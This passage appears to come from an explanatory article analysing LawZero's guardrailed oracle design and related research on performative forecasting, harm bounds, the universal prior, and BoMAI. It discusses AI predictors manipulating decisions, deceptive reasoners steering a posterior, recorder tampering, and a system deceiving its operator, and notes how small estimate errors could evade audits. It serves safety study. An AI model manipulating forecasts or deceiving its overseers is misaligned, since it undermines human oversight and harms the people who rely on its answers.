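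Training on a fixed set of old records satisfies LawZero's informal rule, provided that no other part of the process reintroduces feedback from consequences. It does not guarantee blindness to consequences, because very different oracles can fit the same records equally well. One might report its estimated probabilities. Another might try to maximise its total accuracy over all future questions, which would give it a reason to encourage many easy ones. A third might try to minimise its total error by discouraging people from asking anything.

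Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting, because it is simpler. An oracle that distorts its forecasts must compute the honest probabilities and then do further calculations that bring no benefit in training. This makes honest reporting more plausible but does not prove that training will produce it. They consider full blindness unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to change training to make it more likely.

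Some versions of blindness would also conflict with LawZero's design. The surest way to stop an oracle from using its influence is to prevent it from modeling that influence at all, but a guardrail has to predict what releasing an answer would do. LawZero's predictor must therefore model its own influence in detail, and the safety case depends on training not producing a network that uses this information to choose its answers.

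## Choosing an answer when the answer changes the result

A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, supposes that announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that the actual chance of success. All three answers are self-consistent, so any of them would be accurate if the oracle gave it. More evidence about the startup would not help the oracle choose between them, because it can already predict what each answer would lead to.

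Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. A self-consistent forecast p is the true probability, so its average quadratic score is p(1 − p).

| Announced chance of success | Average quadratic score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Lower scores are better, so 0.8 is a less accurate forecast than 0.1 or 0.9, which tie. The startup probably fails after a forecast of 0.1 and probably succeeds after one of 0.9. Allowing false forecasts doesn't break the tie. Heitzig also gives a numerical version of the example, with a formula for the reaction function, in which forecasts of 0 and 1 lead to success rates of 5 and 95 per cent respectively, and both have an average quadratic score of 0.05.

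Something other than accuracy must therefore determine the answer, even if the predictor has no stake in the outcome. If developers retrain the predictor on past results, its initial forecast determines which answer it reaches. In the numerical version, retraining leads to 0.1 from any forecast below 0.8 and to 0.9 from any forecast above it. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom to favour some outcomes, such as ones that are easier to predict.

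Many questions have only one self-consistent answer. A smooth reaction function can have two only if its slope is at least 1 somewhere. Between self-consistent answers of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the forecast and the resulting chance of success both rise by 0.8, so the average slope is 1. A proof that the slope is always below 1 would therefore rule out a second answer. In the earlier bank example, the slope is 0.5 and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6.

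The slope of the reaction function depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Multiple answers are a danger mainly with trackers, because hermits' reaction function slopes downward and so can match the forecast at only one point.

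### When a self-consistent answer exists

Even when publishing a forecast changes the outcome, a correct public forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved it for election forecasts the same year. They answered economists and philosophers who had doubted that a public forecast of social events could be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Karl Popper later called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect.

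Suppose a system forecasts a single probability p, and f(p) is the event's actual probability after that forecast is given. Since f(p) lies between 0 and 1, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

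Continuity guarantees at least one answer, but it doesn't limit the number of answers or help anyone find them. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In richer settings, there can be no answer at all. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data (*On the predictability of economic events*, 1980).

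Thresholds often break continuity. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance is 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it. No forecast is correct for these patients, because any forecast above 70 per cent lowers the chance to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, with an average quadratic score of 0.13, but it falls just short of triggering extra care, so these patients die at the higher rate.

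A forecaster can still be correct on average if it chooses its forecasts at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that this is possible even if the reaction function jumps, and that learning such forecasts often takes no more data than ordinary prediction. In the intensive care unit, the system could announce slightly more than 70 per cent for two patients in seven, chosen at random, and exactly 70 per cent for the rest. About 70 per cent would then die, as forecast. If it announced 71 per cent for everyone, the forecast would be badly wrong, but only 20 per cent would die.

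### Written rules in the scaffold

LawZero's design leaves the choice to the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues define a consistency condition for a released value q, where Q is the predictor's estimate for event y given context x:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The scaffold can query the predictor for the probability of success if it released 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and keep the values that match the resulting predictions. The predictor makes no choice, because each question has only one correct posterior. If several values match, the scaffold picks one by a written rule that auditors can inspect. Bengio and colleagues allow rules based on calibration, on how closely a value matches its prediction, or on which value has the lowest predicted probability of harm.

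This guarantees that the released forecast is still accurate after people read it, to within the predictor's error, and that the reason for choosing it is recorded. It does not guarantee a good outcome, which depends on which harm the rule specifies. If that harm is the startup's collapse, the rule selects 0.9. If it is investors losing more than £10m, the rule may select 0.1, because nobody would invest that much after such a forecast.

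A scaffold that picks the least harmful answer is choosing an output for its consequences, so the whole system is an agent by the definition used here. Bengio and colleagues accept this, because they want to make any such agency explicit. Hudson and Treutlein object that choosing the answer that is better for humanity brings back the alignment problem that oracles were meant to avoid. The problem is smaller than for a general agent, because the rule chooses only among a few self-consistent forecasts, but the developers still have to decide which outcomes are worse.

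Small prediction errors can also give the scaffold more candidate answers to choose from. In the numerical version of the startup example, any forecast between 0.8 and 0.9 leads to a chance of success within half a percentage point of that forecast. If the predictor's estimates were off by that much, the scaffold could mistake any forecast in this range for a self-consistent one. Picking the candidate with the lowest estimated harm would then tend to favour candidates whose harm the predictor had underestimated.

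If no value meets the condition, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing one that comes close. In the intensive care unit, a forecast of 70 per cent is 20 points too low, while the smallest forecast that triggers extra care is 50 points too high. The scaffold would therefore release the forecast of 70 per cent, and 90 per cent of these patients would die. If patients without a forecast also get no extra care, the guardrail would not withhold this answer, because releasing it would add no deaths. Under a rule that put lower harm first, the scaffold would release a forecast above 70 per cent, which would save most of the patients but would be known to be false when it was released.

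### Competition between predictors

Another approach is to ask for a prediction for each possible decision. The intensive care unit could ask for the chance of death with extra care and without it. If the predictor reported its actual estimates, the unit would see 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it, and would give the care.

Training a single predictor on such questions creates a new incentive to misreport, because people can score only the forecast for the option they choose. An honest forecast has an average quadratic score, where lower is better, of 0.16 with extra care and 0.09 without it, so the predictor scores better if the unit withholds care. It can cause the unit to do so by reporting 90 per cent without care and 95 per cent with it. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive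 if there is one predictor and the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and reward each for beating the others' average score. Suppose one predictor says that 95 per cent of patients will die with extra care and its rival says 20 per cent. The unit believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so it gives the care. The first predictor scores 0.72 on average and the rival 0.16, where lower is better, so the rival gains 0.56 and the first loses the same amount. Neither can gain by making the result more predictable, because that would improve both scores equally.

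Hudson proves that this works in every equilibrium, meaning every set of forecasts in which no predictor could do better by changing its own. The decision maker picks the option they truly prefer, and all forecasts for that option are honest. The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected reward is zero in equilibrium, and then rules out two kinds of lie:

- If someone's exaggerated forecast gets a bad option chosen, a rival can forecast that option honestly without changing the choice, and earn a positive reward.
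- If a predictor understates the best option, a rival can forecast it honestly, make sure it is chosen, and earn a positive reward.

Both cases contradict the zero reward, so neither can be an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can work. Developers are therefore unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

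Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded ordinary predictors for their effect on the simulated user's decision. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. Predictors trained with a zero-sum reward became more accurate on both measures, and the user did better.

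In a second experiment, Hudson began with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Zero-sum training that compared two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. This suggests that competition can correct manipulation as well as prevent it, at least in a network this small.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. They have little reason to be honest about options that nobody chooses, although some random choice among acceptable options can strengthen that incentive. The list of options must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so a predictor could still influence which dish the diner orders. A more detailed list need not be slow to search, since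 repeatedly halving a list of 1,000 options takes about ten comparisons.

This scheme is harder to apply to a bank run, because thousands of depositors make their own decisions and no single decision maker can promise to follow the rule. Scoring predictors on live results would also conflict with LawZero's ban on training signals that depend on the effects of released answers.

### The forecast for an unread answer

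The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. This forecast is unique as long as people agree on what an unread answer means. In the numerical version of the startup example, 40 per cent of such startups succeed without a forecast, so the oracle outputs 0.4. But publishing 0.4 lowers the chance of success to 31 per cent.

Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise, that nobody will read it, is false. The founder wants to know what will happen to the startup once its investors have seen the forecast, but the oracle predicts what would happen if they hadn't.

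The choice among self-consistent forecasts can return when there is more than one oracle. Two counterfactual oracles that forecast the same startup can end up close to a self-consistent forecast, as the two firms' bank oracles did. The startup has three such forecasts, so the result may again depend on where the two oracles start.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The probability after announcing the set should lie within it, but this requirement alone is too weak, because it allows {0.1}, {0.9} and the whole range from 0 to 1. It also doesn't single out a smallest set, since {0.1} and {0.9} don't overlap.

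Heitzig therefore requires strong self-consistency. A reader may narrow the set, for example by planning for its lowest value. A set C is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part of C and act on it. The parts include the empty set, which stands for no answer. In symbols,

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f now gives the probability of the event after readers act on a set. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists. The argument has five steps:

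1. For any set C, let F(C) contain every probability that can result when readers act on some part of C. Strong self-consistency then means F(C) = C.
2. Enlarging C adds new parts and removes none, so F(C) can only grow or stay the same.
3. Call C self-contained if F(C) lies inside C. The whole range from 0 to 1 is self-contained, so at least one such set exists.
4. Let L contain the values that all self-contained sets share. L lies inside each of these sets, so by step 2 F(L) lies inside each of them too. F(L) therefore lies inside L, which makes L self-contained.
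5. By step 2 again, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is self-contained as well. L must then lie inside F(L), and the two sets are equal.

Every strongly self-consistent set is self-contained and so includes L, which makes L the smallest such set. L is never empty, because it includes the probability that results when no answer is given. The argument doesn't need continuity, so it also covers the intensive care unit. If patients without a forecast get no extra care, the smallest set in that case is {0.2, 0.9}. From this set, the doctors can correctly infer that the death rate depends on what they do, but not which rate goes with which treatment.

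The smallest set can have gaps, so Heitzig also considers a version that reports only intervals. He assumes that the reaction to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that the reaction to an interval stays within the range of reactions to the single values in it. Under these assumptions, he proves that the smallest interval runs from the probability when no answer is given to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating from that probability would reach.

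For the bank, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. If a missing forecast has the same effect as a forecast of 0, the bank fails 30 per cent of the time when the oracle gives no answer. Repeatedly updating the forecast from 0.3 brings it to 0.6, as retraining did. The oracle therefore reports a range of 0.3 to 0.6.

This range leaves out information the oracle has. Someone who would withdraw their savings at a 50 per cent risk can't tell from it whether to do so. If depositors act on any value in the range, the true probability must lie between 0.45 and 0.6, because even the lowest value would lead to a probability of 0.45 once they reacted to it. Values below 0.45 matter only if nobody acts on the report. The bank has only one self-consistent forecast, 0.6, so reporting a range here loses precision without avoiding a choice between forecasts.

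Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use a range better by checking its upper end and referring a case to a person when the safety limit falls inside the range. But the oracle must first estimate how people would react to every range it might report, including ranges it has never published, and Heitzig leaves open how to do this.

### Whether removing the choice removes the danger

Heitzig aims to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence, and the startup example shows how much influence remains. In the numerical version, a forecast with a wide range unsettles people and pulls the chance of success back towards 40 per cent, which is what it would be without a forecast. The same oracle, with the same beliefs, has very different effects under different rules for answering.

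| Rule | Published answer | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | None | 40% |
| Forecast for an unread answer | 0.4 | 31% |
| Self-consistent forecast least likely to end in collapse | 0.9 | 90% |
| Self-consistent forecast that limits investors' losses | 0.1 | 10% |
| Smallest interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | 22% |
| Smallest set that includes all three self-consistent forecasts | 0.1 to 0.9 | 41% |

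The smallest interval gives the oracle no choice to make, but publishing it nearly halves the startup's chance of success compared with silence. The interval excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because updating from 0.4 leads down to 0.1. Heitzig offers the wider set in the last row for people who want to treat all the self-consistent forecasts alike, and acknowledges that choosing between the two is a real modelling decision. Whoever makes that decision affects the founder's prospects, though they may make it years before she asks her question.

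Fixing the rule in advance still helps, because a designer who doesn't know which startups will come up cannot easily favour one of them, and an auditor can check that the scaffold followed the rule. The network also no longer makes the final selection, which removes one way for it to pursue a hidden aim.

But the rule depends on the network's estimates. Suppose the chance of success without a forecast is 0.81 and the conditions of the interval theorem hold. The correct report is then 0.81 to 0.9. If the network estimates that chance at 0.79, the report becomes 0.1 to 0.79. An error of 0.02, whether accidental or deliberate, would replace an encouraging answer with a discouraging one, and an auditor who checked only the selection rule would find nothing wrong. LawZero's scaffold has the same weakness, because it relies on the network to estimate the reaction to each candidate and the harm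 it would cause.

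## Asking whether a perfectly accurate predictor would be safe

Better training should reduce the errors in the estimates that LawZero's scaffold relies on, but it would not make the system safe if a predictor with no errors would still be dangerous. Anyone judging the proof should therefore examine the ideal predictor before the real one.

The ideal predictor always gives the posterior probability, Pₙ, even on subjects where it has little data and Pₙ is badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when every answer matches Pₙ.

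### Keeping claims apart from facts

Bayes' rule treats every item in the dataset as true. If a dataset listed "this bank is sound" as an observation, the posterior probability of that statement would be 100 per cent. If it also listed "this bank is not sound", no possible world would fit the data, so the posterior would be undefined. Text from the internet is full of errors and contradictions, so LawZero's design requires developers to rewrite it before training, a step called contextualization.

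Rewriting turns each item into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. Most text becomes a communication act, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim by the Flat Earth Society.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
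| Raw text | The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² |
| Record in the dataset | Communication act; source: the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions; date: 2025; claim: the sentence above |
| Separate statement, not in the dataset | The sentence above, as a statement about the world that is either true or false |

The record in the second row is true even though the claim inside it is false. The predictor should assign the statement in the third row a probability close to zero, because it uses all the evidence and the statement conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

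An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that 70 per cent of banks are sound, and that chief executives call their bank sound 99 per cent of the time when it is and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't. A record of a chief executive calling the bank sound raises the probability that it is sound from 70 to only 72 per cent. The predictor can also forecast what a chief executive will say, and it gives a 96 per cent chance that they will call the bank sound. A system that has only learned to continue human text gives the 96 per cent figure, even when its user meant to ask whether the bank is sound.

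Giving the factual question its intended meaning is harder in subjects with few direct measurements. LawZero's design includes a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might explain a record. When a record reports that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor then has to estimate the probability of X, and training corrects the estimate if it makes the records harder to explain.

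Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the best explanations, because a single fact about a drug can explain what hundreds of doctors, patients and journals say about it. This is plausible where people regularly encounter the fact, but less so where a whole profession shares a mistake. In that case, "X is true" and "well-informed people believe X" explain the same records about equally well, so the records alone do not determine which meaning the predictor will learn for "X is true". Bengio and colleagues present the assumption as one to test, for instance by checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They have specified what the rewriting must achieve but have not given an algorithm for it.

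### The named harm and its two limits

The designers choose a harmful event, H, and describe it in ordinary language. One of LawZero's examples is the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. If the wording is ambiguous, the posterior can spread its probability over several readings, so a plausible dangerous reading adds to the estimated risk.

For each answer, the guardrail calculates how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. If releasing the answer would lower the log-odds, the guardrail counts the increase as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase is at or above a threshold α.

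In the earlier bank example, H is the bank's failure. The bank fails 30 per cent of the time without a forecast and 60 per cent of the time after the self-consistent forecast of 0.6. The log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0.41, an increase of 1.25. With α set at 0.5, the scaffold would withhold this forecast but release one that raised the probability of failure from 30 to 41 per cent.

The same threshold would allow a rise from 1 in a million to about 1.65 in a million. A limit in log-odds therefore caps the factor by which the odds of harm can increase, but working out how many extra disasters it allows also requires knowing how likely the harm was to begin with. To avoid infinite log-odds, the definitions raise any probability below a chosen floor to that floor. If the floor were 1 in 10,000, an answer that raised the risk of a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 would count as no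 increase.

A second limit, A_safe, covers the whole deployment. The quantity a_H(Q) is the increase in the log-odds of H when the scaffold releases everything that predictor Q's guardrail lets through, compared with releasing nothing. These log-odds use probabilities from the posterior Pₙ, not from Q. A predictor Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe.

The ideal predictor is safe by this standard if

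a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe.

Bengio and colleagues assume this condition, which they call guardrail adequacy, without proving it. It does not follow from the guardrail's rule, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and small increases in risk can add up across answers. Someone has to establish the condition separately for each harm and each way of deploying the system.

The condition can also miss harm, because it uses Pₙ to estimate the effects of Pₙ's own forecasts. Suppose the data include no case of depositors reacting to a forecast, and the prior favours theories in which they ignore forecasts. Pₙ would then predict that publishing a forecast has almost no effect. The ideal predictor would easily meet the condition, even though the bank would still fail twice as often.

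### What follows in the limit

If the condition holds, the trained predictor is safe in the limit of increasing computing power. As computing power grows and the data stay fixed, the predictor's answers approach those of Pₙ. Its guarded outputs then approach the guarded outputs of Pₙ, so its risk approaches a_H(Pₙ), which is at most A_safe by assumption. Bengio and colleagues offer this argument as a fallback for readers who reject their further assumption about which imperfect predictors training is likely to produce.

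Before anyone relies on the fallback, the guardrail's threshold needs attention, because the decision changes abruptly there. If an answer increases risk by exactly α, the ideal guardrail withholds it, but a guardrail whose predictor underestimates the increase by any amount releases it. The two guardrails can still disagree about that answer however accurate the predictor becomes. A guardrail that uses a trained predictor therefore needs a threshold lower than α by more than the predictor's error.

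The accuracy assumption in LawZero's paper also allows large errors to persist for a long time on a few rare questions, because it requires only that large errors become rare among the questions people ask. A small average error therefore doesn't rule out harm that depends on those few questions.

### Bounding the harm in the real world

LawZero's condition measures harm by the posterior's estimate. In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried to bound the probability of harm under the true theory of the world, which nobody knows. A theory here is a complete account of how the data arise, including how likely each action is to cause harm. Their bound is the probability of harm under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

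One theorem covers independent data, where each observation is a separate draw from the same source. It requires a list of distinct theories that includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero. As observations accumulate, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1. The bound is the probability of harm under whichever theory has the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a higher product only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the bound cannot be lower than the true probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed to reach this point.

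Most real data are not independent, since what people do today depends on what happened yesterday. The true theory may then never have the highest posterior probability, but the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the posterior to a share price that is never expected to rise. If the price had more than a δ chance of growing by a factor of 1/δ, buying the share and waiting for that rise would make money on average, which contradicts the assumption.

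The second rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is not the guardrail's threshold.) The bound is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

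Suppose operators must decide whether to publish a warning about a bank, and the harm is a run by depositors. The chance of a run after a warning is 1, 5 or 40 per cent under three different theories, each with a prior of one third. The evidence is a set of past warnings about similar banks, none of which led to a run. For the second rule, δ is 10 per cent and α is 0.033, just under a third of δ.

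| Past warnings without a run | Posterior of the 40% theory | Average over all theories | Bound for independent data | Bound for dependent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 15.3% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 5.4% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5% | 40% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 5% | 5% |
| 40 | Almost 0 | 1.6% | 1% | 5% |

With a limit of 10 per cent, operators who used the average would publish after four quiet warnings, while those who used either of the cautious rules would wait. LawZero's guardrail uses the average, because the posterior probability of harm is an average over theories, so its safety margin has to make up for the average being less cautious than the other two rules.

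The table also shows errors that each theorem allows. If the 40 per cent theory is true, there is a 4.7 per cent chance of six quiet warnings in a row, after which the second rule understates the risk. This is within the 10 per cent chance of failure that the rule's theorem allows. After 40 quiet warnings in a row, the first rule gives a bound of 1 per cent. If the 5 per cent theory is true, a run like this has a 13 per cent chance of happening, and the bound is then a fifth of the true risk. The first rule's theorem allows this because it guarantees only that the rule will be right eventually.

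Caution can also prevent learning. If the operators had no past warnings to study and applied either rule with a 10 per cent limit, they would never publish a warning, and so would never learn that depositors were calm. The 2024 paper does not settle how to limit such overcaution, but suggests that a human mentor might demonstrate harmless actions.

Both theorems fail if the true theory is not on the list. The paper gives the example of a fair coin and two theories, one saying that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If heads is the harm and the theories give it probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the bound will repeatedly fall to 40 per cent, below the true risk of 50 per cent.

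A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it weakens the bound. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the payouts, so a 90 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At middling values of α, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. If the theories were about the whole world, the prior of the true one would be far smaller than 1 in 1,024.

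The paper also considers tampering. While the recording works, a theory about whether harm occurred and a theory about whether harm was recorded make the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. If someone disables the recorder, the next observations favour the wrong theory. But with a small enough α, the second rule very probably keeps both theories until the first act of tampering. If the correct theory counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can block that act before it happens.

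### Accurate predictions of harmful writing

A perfect predictor of recordings could likewise fail to distinguish a diamond in a vault from a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses this example, which comes from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others, to explain what a language model predicts. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. A prompt serves as an observation that certain text appeared, and the model predicts what else would appear with it.

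Hubinger and colleagues think this may be the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of such models, but they warn that a model may predict text written by another AI system without the users realising. If that system would be harmful, an accurate prediction of its writing may be harmful too. This can happen even if the predictor has no aims, and a more accurate predictor imitates the other system better.

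Asking for better work can make the problem worse. Suppose a perfect predictor predicts that AI systems will write 10 per cent of future research papers. A brilliant proof appears in 1 in 100 papers by AI systems and 1 in 10,000 papers by people. If a user asks the predictor to continue a paper that contains such a proof, the probability that the author is an AI rises from 10 to 92 per cent. If 5 per cent of those AI authors would plant something harmful in their work, the predictor will continue the paper as a harmful author would in almost 5 per cent of cases.

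Hubinger and colleagues' main proposed remedy is to choose prompts that point to trustworthy human authors. But a prompt can supply only observations, which may have several causes. A page headed with a newspaper's name may be a forgery, and a date may be wrong, so the user has to anticipate what the model will infer from each detail.

LawZero's rewriting of the data handles questions of fact better. A user can ask whether a proof is valid instead of asking what text would follow it. If a harmful AI system wrote that the proof was valid, the dataset records only that the system wrote this. The answer should then depend on the evidence for the proof, provided that "the proof is valid" has its intended meaning.

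The protection does not cover every use of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor keeps the information needed to imitate text, because a scaffold could ask for the probability of each possible next word in a document. A scaffold that did this repeatedly and published the result would bring back the problem Hubinger and colleagues describe, and the guardrail would then have to recognise the harm in the finished text. LawZero's argument for honesty therefore applies much better to an oracle that gives probabilities for statements than to one that writes essays or computer code.

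### Manipulative reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that the posterior itself might be corrupt if the prior is general enough. The argument concerns the universal prior, which treats every computer program as a possible theory of the data and halves its weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses a universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe's output match that person's data, and change the output when a prediction mattered.

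Such a program might be shorter than the correct theory, which has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe to find the data. The simulated beings can work out for themselves which data are worth predicting, which may save some of the bits needed to specify the location.

Suppose the correct program is 1,000 bits long and the manipulative one is 990. The manipulative program then starts with 1,024 times the weight. Both predict all the past data perfectly, so the ratio never changes and the manipulative program has 99.9 per cent of the posterior. Someone then asks about an action with a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the manipulative program puts the chance at almost zero. The perfect predictor answers 0.05 per cent. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

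Nobody knows whether the argument works. It depends on whether simulated beings would have a motive to interfere, whether they could reproduce our data in enough detail, and whether their program would be the shorter one. No computer can run the universal prior, so no experiment can settle these points directly. A prior that also penalises running time or memory would make simulated universes much less likely. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions of causal models. Those descriptions can be written in language, mathematics or code of any length, so the prior is general enough for the argument to apply.

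They have three replies. The first is that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent, since Bayes' rule gives it no goal. This is true, but Christiano's argument requires only that the posterior repeat predictions chosen by a malicious agent inside one of its theories, which it can do without having a goal.

The second reply is that people could detect a malicious explanation by asking the predictor how it explains its data. That might work if the explanation were in plain language. But the predictor also assigns the probabilities to its own explanations, and under Christiano's assumptions the simulated beings control those probabilities too.

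Their third reply is that a posterior which really models a malicious agent will predict harm from that agent, so the guardrail will withhold more answers. This works for a malicious agent within our world, such as a swindler or a hostile AI system, whose future actions the theory predicts, but it fails for agents who choose the theory's predictions, because they would choose a low estimate of harm whenever they wanted the scaffold to release an answer. The ideal predictor could then satisfy a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe, a test that also relies on Pₙ, even though its answers caused the disaster.

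Another requirement in LawZero's design, that every future event follow the same causal mechanism as some past event, may help more. It rules out the crudest kind of switch, in which a theory introduces a new law of nature when its predictions become deceptive, but it still allows a mechanism that has always contained an exception for circumstances that have not yet arisen.

The pessimistic bound for dependent data would also help in the example. If α were small enough to keep the correct program, which has 0.1 per cent of the posterior, the bound would be at least 50 per cent and the scaffold would withhold the answer. But the proof requires α to be less than δ times the prior of the true theory. For a program of 1,000 bits and a δ of 10 per cent, that limit is roughly 1 divided by a 300-digit number. An α that small would keep so many theories that some would almost certainly predict disaster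 from any action.

### A proof for a question-answerer in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) met the same difficulty in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* when they tried to prove that a very capable system would not seek power. Their design, BoMAI, is a reward-maximising agent rather than a predictor, but its safety depends on what an ideal Bayesian learner comes to believe.

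1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and an episode begins.
2. The system displays text. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. Opening the door ends the episode, and any rewards still to come are zero.
4. The system chooses its text to maximise the reward for the current episode only.

The system's rewards for an episode are fixed before anything it says can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase them. In a causal influence diagram of the set-up, no path runs from the system's text through the outside world to the rewards it is trying to maximise.

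But the system has to learn this, and it might learn something else. It could model the reward as the number the operator types, or as whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. Under the second model, the system could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. The two models fit the data equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring influence diagram does not by itself show that the system will behave well.

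They dealt with this by changing the prior. A model of the world may use unlimited memory between episodes, but each unit of memory it uses during an episode multiplies its prior weight by β, a number below 1. With β at 0.9, a model that needs 100 extra units starts with about 1/38,000 of the weight it would otherwise have. The idea is that a model in which the outside world affects the current rewards must use memory to track that world during the episode, while a correct model needs to track only the room.

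The theorem concerns benign models, in which the current episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that the system's text has caused. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the system will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a benign model. The theorem does not identify that episode or guarantee anything before it. The system must also consider every computable model of the world, so nobody can build it.

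The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption. If a compact but dangerous model exists, the penalty may favour it.

Michael Cohen offered cash prizes on an internet forum for objections to the proof. The list of winners in his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* shows where critics thought the proof was weakest. Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately might have a short description. Christiano won $90 for an objection to basing the prior on the length of a program's description, and $35 for suggesting that simulated aliens could turn simple models of the world into fast approximations. Because memory use isn't penalized between episodes, such aliens might do their planning then and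 leave only a compact set of instructions for the episode, which would directly undermine the assumption.

Another of Christiano's prizes was for the difference between answers that are good and answers that look good to a person. The paper accepts that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that it must be correct only as far as the operator can spot errors. It treats deceiving the operator as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, because BoMAI gains nothing from harm outside the room. But an operator who believes a wrong answer can still leave the room and act on it.

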